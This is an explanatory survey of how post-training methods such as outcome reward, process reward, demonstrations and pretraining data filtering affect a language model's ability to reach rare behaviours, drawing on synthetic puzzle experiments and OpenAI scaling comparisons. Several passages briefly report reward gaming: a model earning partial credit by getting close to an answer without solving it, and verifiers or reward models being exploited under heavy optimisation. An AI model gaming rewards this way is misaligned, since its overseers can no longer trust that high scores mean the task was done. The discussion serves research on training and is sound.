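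These theorems describe the worst case. In a real model, practice on easier prompts may raise the success rate on harder ones, so that α grows during training. Most real tasks also accept many different answers. The theorems fit long chains of exact steps much better than essays or conversation.

In a synthetic test with 128 tokens and 32 options, four of 32 groups of prompts started with a likelihood of a correct answer below one in a trillion. After 4,000 steps of training with outcome reward, with 1,024 answers per step (about four million in total), their likelihood was still near zero, while prompts that started higher improved. This matches the theory's prediction, but the data were made to fit the theory's assumptions.

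Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, and its base model each attempted 500 mathematics problems 64 times. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but each model had an estimated success rate of zero on a remaining share of problems. This is only loosely consistent with a barrier, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 64 tries 94% of the time. Comparing quantiles also does not show whether the two models failed on the same problems.

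### Feedback on each step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definitions.

An outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if not. A process reward is a sum of scores, one for each intermediate step. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever a checker exists, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give more frequent feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

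Suppose a solution takes six steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.1^6, so if only the final outcome is rewarded, the first success takes about a million tries. If each step is checked instead and the model can retry from the last correct one, each step takes about ten tries and the whole solution takes about 60.

| Steps, each with probability 0.1 | Average tries with outcome reward | Average tries with feedback at each step | Divergence to make success certain, in nats |
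|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 80 | 18.4 |

The last column is the same for both kinds of feedback. Checking the steps makes the solution easier to find, but the model has to move just as far from its starting distribution.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a general version under the same assumptions as before, plus a process reward that correctly indicates after every token whether the answer so far is right. The base model then only has to give reasonable probability to the correct next token after a correct beginning. Even a model that guesses at random gives that token probability 1/k, so the training needed grows with n × k instead of k^n. In the synthetic test, process reward raised the average likelihood on the four groups of prompts that outcome reward had left near zero.

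The following table compares the resources needed in the six-step example, for a margin of 0.1 and a target error of 1%. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the figures are only rough.

| Kind of feedback | Formula | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 / (γ²ε) | 10,000 labelled examples |
| Outcome reward | (1/α + 1/ε) / γ² | 100 million checks |
| Process reward | (n/α_step + 1/ε) / γ² | 16,000 checks |

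Here α is the probability of the whole correct answer, and α_step is the probability of each correct step. Neither appears in the formula for demonstrations. The amount of training imitation needs depends on the margin, which stands in for closeness in parameters in this simple model.

The weak point is the exact process reward, which requires a checker that can determine whether any partial answer is right. Such a checker practically provides the answer, since one can try all k options at each of the n positions and find the solution in at most n × k checks. Anyone with such a checker could usually write demonstrations too. A program may be able to check individual steps of a chess problem or a formal proof, but for most software and most arguments, nobody has an exact check of a half-finished attempt.

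Experiments with real process rewards have mixed results. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on 1,319 test questions was 33.1% without training, 53.8% with outcome reward and 63.7% with process reward. A mixture with 90% of the weight on process reward reached 61.1%, but one with only 10% reached 49.3%, below outcome reward alone. A model that starts at 33% already has plenty of successes to reinforce, so the experiment shows an advantage of denser feedback but doesn't test whether it helps a model that almost never succeeds.

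*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of its process rewards gave a useful learning signal at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. The researchers split the reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, then scored the steps with a judge model, rules that matched intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. They found that a plausible reward for problems such as linear algebra differed substantially from one for logical inference. Feedback on steps can remove an exponential amount of work from training, but only where someone has the resources to make the feedback accurate.

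### Accessible support, and how sharp its edge is

Li and Liu use reachability to define what it means for post-training to create a capability. In their terms, a model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, optimisation and divergence. Post-training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creates one when it enlarges the set. Their position paper distinguishes four regimes and reports no experiments.

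| Regime | The behaviour in the base model | What post-training has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common in ordinary samples | Demonstrations or preferences that make it steady |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but present among many samples | A check that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Behind a series of unlikely or unstable steps | Search, feedback on steps, tools or interaction |
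| Unsupported | No usable probability | New information, such as further pretraining |

This classification helps in comparing imitation with reward. If reward training beats fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, the demonstrations may have lacked the rare successes that the reward picked out. Li and Liu recommend comparing reward training with fine-tuning on answers that a checker has selected. If the two do equally well, the advantage came from the selection of examples.

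The line between elicitation and creation is less sharp than the words suggest. Mathematically, it lies where the base probability is exactly zero, because the logarithm of the ratio between demonstrated and base probability is then infinite. A softmax model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so any practical line has to come from the budget. Even for a behaviour that has a base probability of one in a trillion and appears in every demonstration, the logarithm is 27.6, which is large but finite.

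If a model produces the six-step solution with a probability of one in a million, a developer who can check ten million answers can reach it through tail reweighting. For a developer who can check only a thousand answers from the same model, the solution lies behind a barrier. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the computing budget, and that there is no unique way to estimate it. Much of the dispute over pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, is about which k counts as practical.

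How one describes the behaviour also matters. If a model gives each token of a particular 500-token program a probability of 0.9, it writes exactly that program about once in 10^23 attempts, but it may write some working program in half of them. Before asking whether training created an ability, one has to say which outputs count as showing it.

The two budgets can also give different results for the same target. Welsh comments at one in a billion are outside any ordinary sampling budget but probably within a small budget for demonstrations. If accessible support depends on sampling, a few demonstrations create the ability to write them, but if it includes what a little optimisation can bring out, the same demonstrations only elicit that ability. Li and Liu's definition mentions both budgets without specifying how to combine them. The second reading seems closer to what people usually mean,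 since the model already knew Welsh.

Even so, the distinction is useful for long chains of steps, because the probability of getting every step right falls so quickly as the chain grows. If each step has a probability of 0.1, raising the sampling budget from a thousand answers to a million extends the reach of outcome reward only from three steps to six. A target of 20 steps is out of reach under any reasonable budget.

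*Primitives and Paths* (2026) examines what post-training can do from a given starting point, rather than whether reinforcement learning creates abilities in general. It separately measures whether a model produces complete solutions within a stated budget and whether it has mastered the individual steps. In its synthetic experiments, outcome reward improved only those checkpoints that could already reach some complete solutions. Mastering the steps was not enough. But when the researchers first trained models to combine steps, complete solutions began to appear, and outcome reward then produced large gains.

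## Experiments on the cost of rare behaviours

In theory, outcome reward can teach a behaviour only after the model has produced it by chance, so rarer behaviours take more training. To test this, researchers need to know how probable the behaviour was before the reward training began, which is hard to establish for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens of web text. Some have therefore written the pretraining text themselves. Others have raised or lowered the probability of one output, or removed a subject from the corpus.

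### A puzzle world with a known best move

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on text puzzles in which the player has to leave a room but an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit. Two tools lie beside it, such as a key and a hammer. With a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. With a changed chest, only the hammer works. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has failed can't tell bad luck from a changed chest.

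Suppose 5% of chests are changed. After k failures of the key, the probability that this chest is one of them is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Call this probability b. If the player can use only one more tool, the hammer wins with probability b and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − b), so the hammer is better once b is above 0.44. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

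The pretraining corpus consisted of 9 million games by a scripted Bayesian player that switched tools with probability b. After two failures, it chose the hammer 57% of the time, although always choosing it would have been best. Models with 10.7 million parameters copied this closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning with a reward for leaving the room in time then made the models choose the better tool more often. They chose the hammer only 10% of the time after one failure, when the key is still the better choice, and 77% of the time after two. Depending on the setup, reinforcement learning closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible play.

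To make the right move rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second scripted player, which keeps using the key until it has failed four times. That is too late to win under the move limits in reinforcement learning. Depending on the mix, a switch to the hammer after two failures made up between one in 23 and one in 23,000 decisions in the corpus. The second player switched equally late on all 39 kinds of obstacle in the corpus, so the models couldn't learn to switch early from the 30 kinds that were not part of the test.

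They then ran reinforcement learning from ten base models at each of seven levels of rarity, with three group sizes, making 210 runs in total. At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch, but none of the 90 runs did at one decision in 232 or rarer. Training even reduced the small probability of the rare switch by between a quarter and a half, because using the key still earned rewards on normal chests.

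Of the 210 runs, 53 produced models that learned to switch on all nine tested obstacles, 138 on none and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles in training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The reward had apparently reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure, which had to succeed on at least one obstacle but not on all of them. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so this explanation is untested.

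### Counting the groups that contain a success

Training compares each attempt only with the others in its group, so a group in which every attempt fails changes nothing. A group makes switching to the hammer more likely only if at least one attempt switches in time and wins. Further wins in the same group add little, because one win is enough to have this effect.

Let q be the probability that one attempt at a problem wins by switching. Adding up the chance of at least one such win over all the groups of N attempts in a run gives

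expected successful groups = Σ (1 − (1 − q)^N)

All the quantities in this sum are available before reinforcement learning starts, because q comes from the base model. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated q from the model's probabilities for the relevant moves, since sampling would almost never produce the rarest switches. They fitted a curve to 400 runs, which gives a run a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80.

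A simplified calculation shows why group size matters. Each run makes 102,400 attempts, and 5% of problems have a changed chest. Winning after two failures takes six moves (take the key, use it twice, take the hammer, use it and leave). The move limit varies from four to seven, so only half of the changed-chest problems allow enough moves. A late switch can therefore win on about one problem in 40. Suppose q is 1/23 on each of these winnable problems, matching the most frequent level in the corpus.

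| Group size | Problems where a switch can win | Chance that a group on one of them succeeds | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning, from the fitted curve | Runs that learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 640 | 16% | 104 | 97% | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 160 | 51% | 81 | 91% | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 40 | 94% | 38 | 53% | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 10 | nearly 100% | 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 |

In every row, about 111 attempts win by switching. With groups of 256, these wins fall on ten problems, about 11 to a problem, and most are redundant. With groups of four, they fall on about 100 problems. The number of successful groups can therefore explain the results, but the number of winning attempts can't.

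One run in ten learned when the researchers showed 400 problems once each to groups of 256, but all ten learned when they showed the same problems eight times each. The number of different problems can't explain the difference, because it stayed the same while repetition raised the expected number of successful groups from about 10 to 80.

The count also explains most of the failures at one decision in 232. With groups of four, the same simplified calculation gives about 11 successful groups at the usual budget, 44 at four times the budget and 88 at eight times. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried both larger budgets, and 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Their curve gives 15.1, but they fitted it to all 400 runs, so this agreement is a check on the fit more than a successful forecast. They estimate that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to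 have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer still.

### How well the count carries over to other settings

The count is calculated with q fixed at its starting value, but practice can raise q. With groups of four and a fixed number of groups, 6 of 10 runs learned when each problem appeared once, 8 when it appeared eight times and 10 when it appeared 32 times. The count predicts about 6 in each case. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems that a run had seen eight times. On separate evaluation problems, it had grown 2.5-fold in runs with repeats but fallen to 0.7 of its starting value in runs without them. The count is therefore a lower bound when problems are repeated.

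For the same reason, restarting from the base model wastes effort. With a fixed total budget per seed, nine of ten seeds learned to switch when the budget went into a single run, but only three learned in at least one run when it was split into eight short ones. At least in this puzzle world, a developer whose run has shown no progress would do better to continue it than to start again.

The researchers also changed the training recipe in twelve ways and repeated a set of tests under each, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of attempts or of different problems did. But the number of successful groups needed for an even chance of learning varied. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many, and a strong KL penalty about one and a half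 times as many. A formula fitted to the other settings could not predict the number needed for learning rates or model sizes outside their range. The figure of 35 is therefore specific to this puzzle world and recipe, and a developer using a different environment or recipe would have to measure the threshold again.

Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but these models are all small. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the puzzles on Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the largest of them. It won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid moves, so they could not test the count on it.

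### Raising and suppressing the probability of one sentence

Clay and colleagues changed how likely existing language models were to produce a target text before reinforcement learning. The target was a 68-character film quotation about a box of chocolates, which a program can easily check for. To raise its probability, they fine-tuned each model on film lines, 20% of which were the target. To lower it, they trained the model against the quotation. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning, with a reward for producing the quotation and a deduction for extra text.

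| Model | Unmodified start | After reward training | Raised start | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All four suppressed models started at 0.00% and stayed there. Each figure comes from 10,000 samples, so a model with a measured rate of zero could still have a true probability of around one in 10,000. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 0.48%, only reached 10%.

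The two models differ in size and generation, so this contrast does not show a threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. The comparison within Qwen3-1.7B is better evidence, because the same model reached 98.7% when it started at 14%. Greater size did not make up for a missing behaviour. The unmodified 8-billion-parameter model never produced the quotation, while the smallest model learned it from a start of 8%. However, fine-tuning on the quotation also changes the parameters in other ways, and some of the benefit may come from those changes rather than the higher starting rate.

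### Partial credit

Clay and colleagues also tried dense rewards, which give partial credit to incorrect answers. For the quotation, they used the edit distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the target. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer text. An answer that stops ten characters before the end of the 68-character quotation gets 1 − 10/68, or 0.85, instead of the zero it would get under the pass-or-fail reward.

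The other task was to count the integer solutions to an equation within certain bounds, a competition mathematics problem whose correct answer is 117. A 32-billion-parameter judge model checked each attempt for five intermediate results, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The weights increase so that a model gains more by continuing than by stopping after the easy results. A correct final answer scored 1, and an answer of 118, which counts one solution twice, scored 0.6.

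| Task and model | Start | After pass-or-fail reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Mathematics problem, same model after suppression | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The mathematics result is the most striking, because partial credit brought success where the pass-or-fail reward had nearly stalled. Dense rewards succeeded from starting rates of 0.5% and 3.9%, which are low but not negligible, and produced no exact successes from any start at zero. These data support a narrower claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that dense rewards can teach behaviours with almost no starting probability. Under pass-or-fail rewards, a start of 3.9% was too low for the mathematics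 problem, yet Qwen2-7B learned the quotation almost perfectly from 3.5%, so the starting rate alone doesn't determine how much training a behaviour will need.

Dense rewards also caused problems. On the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B with a raised start matched the exact text less often under dense rewards than under pass-or-fail rewards, though Qwen3-8B reached 100% under both. An answer with one wrong letter already earns 0.985, so correcting it adds little reward. On the mathematics problem, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, although it never gave the right answer. Getting all five intermediate results earns about that much, as does answering 118, so the model had probably learned to get close to the right answer without reaching it.

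The experiment trained and tested the model on the same single problem, and designing the reward required a full solution to that problem. The experiment shows that accurate partial credit can make a rare solution reachable, but it doesn't test whether the model became better at other problems, or whether anyone could design such a reward without knowing the answer.

### Known steps without complete solutions

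A model may be able to perform every step of a task and still almost never produce a whole solution. *Primitives and Paths* studied this case with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and the model was rewarded only if every intermediate string was correct.

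Three small models first learned both operations separately, with nearly perfect accuracy. Some versions then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combining them. All versions went through the same reinforcement learning, with three random seeds each. The table shows the success rate per attempt on 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | No combination examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
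|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

Gemma's success without combination examples was surprising because it had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. The explanation, found later in the training logs, was that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which could be as little as one success in about 20,000 attempts. A developer who had checked only the test problems would have wrongly predicted that reward could not help.

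Testing the individual operations predicted success even less well. In another condition, the models learned the first operation separately but saw the second only inside 300 combination examples. They then failed nearly every isolated test of the second operation, but they could evidently use it inside a longer solution, because their success on whole problems rose from less than 1% to between 17% and 40% after reinforcement learning. The study therefore does not claim that testing individual steps improves a prediction based on how often the model already solves whole problems.

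### Strategies that training had never shown

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used a system of string-rewriting rules in which a program could check every step. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", a model can reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. They pretrained the model on long chains of single steps, some making the string shorter and some longer. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a string to one particular letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

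Many of the problems would exceed the step limit if solved one step at a time, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a" or shortening two parts of a string at once. Training included problems that exceeded the limit by up to two steps, and the test included problems that exceeded it by up to four. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate on them below roughly one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

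At first, training mainly made single steps more reliable. Valid shortcuts began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts in the model's solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing a stable set rather than finding a lucky shortcut each time.

The researchers also ran the comparison that Li and Liu recommend, in which a second model learns by imitating its own successful answers. It improved faster early on, then levelled off. It made plenty of attempts at shortcuts, but many were invalid rewrites that happened to lead to the right letter. In reinforcement learning with groups, the pressure on any feature of an answer has the same sign as

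(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The rewrite appears in half of the successes and all of the failures, so training on reward makes it less common. Imitation discards the failures and copies the successful answers in full, including the invalid rewrite. The average updates of the two methods point in the same direction, so this advantage of reward depends on training with small batches over many rounds.

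Pretraining had to provide practice in continuing a reduction. In the corpora that led to many shortcuts, one shortening step often followed another. Abdulsalam and colleagues made a control corpus with about as many shortening steps in total but fewer in succession, and models trained on it developed far fewer shortcuts. Counting how often each step appears would not have revealed this difference between the corpora.

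These results seem to conflict with those of *Primitives and Paths*, where two of the three models gained nothing because they never produced a complete solution. The mix of training problems probably explains the difference. Sixty per cent of the rewriting problems were short enough to solve one step at a time, so the model received rewards from the beginning, and what it learned on easy problems carried over to hard ones. The puzzle-world models likewise learned to switch on obstacles where they had never tried switching. A developer therefore needs the model to solve some of the training problems, but not necessarily the hardest ones. The worst-case theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu does not cover this kind of transfer.

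### Whether a new combination is a new behaviour

Whether reinforcement learning created a new behaviour here depends on whether we count single steps or complete solutions. The base model could already apply the rules one at a time, but it didn't produce a complete solution to any of the hardest rewriting problems in 1,024 attempts. Complete solutions are more useful to count when predicting what a model will do, because a user can't do much with the separate steps.

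A further experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues gives some idea of how far such combinations extend. They taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, using unfamiliar symbols for the gates so that the model couldn't just recall the usual rules. Reinforcement learning with a limit of 128 tokens again produced valid shortcuts. The trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time within that limit, with 16 attempts at each, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts.

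The shortcuts worked with new variable names, so the model had not just memorised strings. It also correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of 9 cases, although no training problem had required this. This rule resembles the shortcuts that training did require, because "Y xor Y" is always false and drops out in the same way. But the model never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X in 11 opportunities. That rule is equally valid, but no part of it reduces to a constant. The new behaviour apparently extended only to rules very similar to those the reward had required, though four rules are too few to show where it stops. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data also probably included Boolean algebra, and the unfamiliar symbols may not have fully disguised it.

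### What small models and synthetic tasks can show

Synthetic experiments are good at establishing causes. If two corpora differ only in how often a player switches tools, any difference in what models then learn from reinforcement learning must come from that or from chance. Synthetic experiments can also refute a general claim with one counterexample. For instance, the two Qwen models in *Primitives and Paths* show that mastering every step is not always enough.

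These experiments are much less useful for estimating what training a large model would cost. The obstacles in the puzzle world share one pattern, which may be why the model learned either everything or nothing in each run. A real collection of programming tasks needs many skills, and a model might learn them at different times. Real tasks also have many acceptable answers, and nobody can calculate the probability of success exactly. The four studies of reinforcement learning are recent preprints, some with only three random seeds per condition, and have not yet been independently replicated. The general finding that learning depends on early successes is fairly secure, because separate groups found it with different tasks and models. The numerical thresholds and the explanations in terms of habits or shortcuts are more tentative.

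### Removing knowledge before pretraining

Researchers also test the same dependence in models trained on natural text, by removing a subject from the pretraining corpus and measuring how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology with possible harmful uses, and measured the models' knowledge with a benchmark of related but harmless questions. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.4% of those in the final stage of pretraining. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and a version of the filter that used a classifier took less than 1% of the training computation.

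The filtered models resisted recovery of the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Yet before this training, both kinds of model did about equally poorly on the questions. A low success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much training on text would restore the knowledge. A small change to the parameters can restore suppressed knowledge, whereas a filtered model has to learn most of it.

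The extra training is modest in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can afford a short training run can usually afford a longer one. They expect good training text to be the greater expense, and mention that the benchmark they used and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt.

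More precise filtering can make the knowledge much rarer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless test case and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole medical documents raised the largest model's loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual medical tokens, including those in otherwise unrelated documents, raised it to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth.

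The training needed to restore the knowledge rose much less. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to recover the knowledge as a model that had gone through unlearning, a form of suppression after pretraining. A model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Filtering is therefore not always far more durable than suppression, and the difference depends a good deal on how thorough the filtering is.

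It is unclear whether recovery takes more or less training, relative to pretraining, as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of pretraining tokens needed rose with model size.

Filtering may also work only for some kinds of target. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model trained without them lacks it, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no particular facts and can arise from almost any text. They filtered their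 own models only for knowledge, but they also tested models from one of the toxic-text studies, and the filtered ones did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones.

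## Cases from language model scaling

Developers rarely change only one thing at a time in a large language model, so comparisons at that scale isolate the effect of each change less well than experiments on small models. The large-scale comparisons still give a rough idea of how much of a target property comes from more pretraining and how much from selecting directly for the target.

### Three early comparisons

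Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI compared large models with smaller ones that they had trained for the target itself, or whose outputs they had filtered for it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covers summaries of Reddit posts, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) covers school mathematics, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covers requests from OpenAI's customers. The models are now of historical interest, but their sizes and training are better documented than those of most current models.

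| Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Result | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences | Ten times the size, trained on summaries that people wrote | Raters preferred the small model's summary to a human-written one 61% of the time, and the large model's 43% | Length, quality of the demonstrations |
| School mathematics | 6 billion parameters, with a verifier choosing among 100 answers | 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned, one answer | The small model was slightly more accurate | Computation per question |
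| Instructions | 1.3 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations and preferences | 175 billion parameters, base model | Raters preferred the small model's answers | Choice of prompts and raters |

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The larger model was instead trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, both good and poor.

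The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of better data. The researchers could not afford an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so nobody knows how well imitation of good summaries would have done. Models trained on preferences also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap for models of 6.7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning at that size took about 320 GPU-days, and the preference comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work.

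Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the supervised model's probabilities could identify the better of two summaries. When both summaries came from models trained on preferences, raters preferred the more probable one at most half the time. Larger supervised models did not reliably do better, whereas the reward model agreed with the raters 62% of the time. For these summaries, predictive loss was no longer a useful proxy for quality, although the reward model also failed when the researchers optimised against it too hard.

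### Replacing model size with more attempts

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 7,500 school mathematics problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. On new problems, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. The researchers estimated that this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

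However, the smaller system uses more computation per question. Writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model and reading them with another of the same size takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with a 175-billion-parameter model. The two would use the same amount at about 15 solutions. But the developer avoids pretraining a model 29 times as large, which would take about 29 times as much computation on the same text. The verifier therefore suits a few hard questions better than a service that answers millions of easy ones.

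The verifier did not help when there were few training problems. Accuracy fell with more than 400 candidate solutions per question, probably because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in model size and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters, nearly 60,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They called the extrapolation naive, and it was far too pessimistic. By 2024, frontier models did so well that OpenAI no longer considered the problems useful for comparing models. The estimate was based on a fixed training method, and even small changes in method could greatly affect accuracy. When the 6-billion-parameter model had to answer without writing out the steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

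### Why a small model beat GPT-3 at following instructions

To train InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to another 33,000. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used the reward model for reinforcement learning. For the 175-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and reinforcement learning took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day.) Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the two later stages added less than 2%.

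The best evidence that GPT-3 could already follow instructions is how much a good prompt helped. Raters preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of instruction-following before each request. The prompt removed about half of the gap in log-odds, the usual scale for such comparisons, without changing any of GPT-3's parameters. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prompt.

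GPT-3's failures also suggest that it lacked the tendency to follow instructions more than the ability. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more French requests for stories. This is a reasonable continuation, since a request for a story on the web may well be followed by similar requests. InstructGPT wrote the story, although more than 96% of its post-training data was in English. When asked a question about a piece of code, GPT-3 answered about half the time and otherwise continued the text in some other way. These examples resemble the Welsh comments discussed earlier, where the base model has the ability but rarely uses it in that setting.

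The amount of post-training does not explain the result. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than the model trained on the 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification. But classification and question answering together made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

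Even within fine-tuning, the proxy (loss on held-out demonstrations) stopped improving after one pass through the data, while the target (human ratings) kept improving. The researchers therefore trained for 16 passes and chose the final checkpoint by its reward model score.

Size still matters. The comparison trained only the small model on the target, whereas a test of size would give both models the same training. Stiennon and colleagues made that comparison for summaries, and their 6.7-billion-parameter model clearly beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The small InstructGPT was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, which was not true of the larger versions. Its training also relied on a larger model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-3 would probably have had a better chance of winning on difficult mathematics or programming.

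The prompts favoured InstructGPT because most came from people using its earlier versions. But the result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with contractors who had supplied no training data. These contractors, though, came from the same agencies as those who had supplied it, and were not a sample of users in general.

### Reasoning models

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to use long chains of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with the company's earlier model GPT-4o, with one answer per question:

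| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics questions | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology questions | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge and reasoning | 88.0% | 90.8% |

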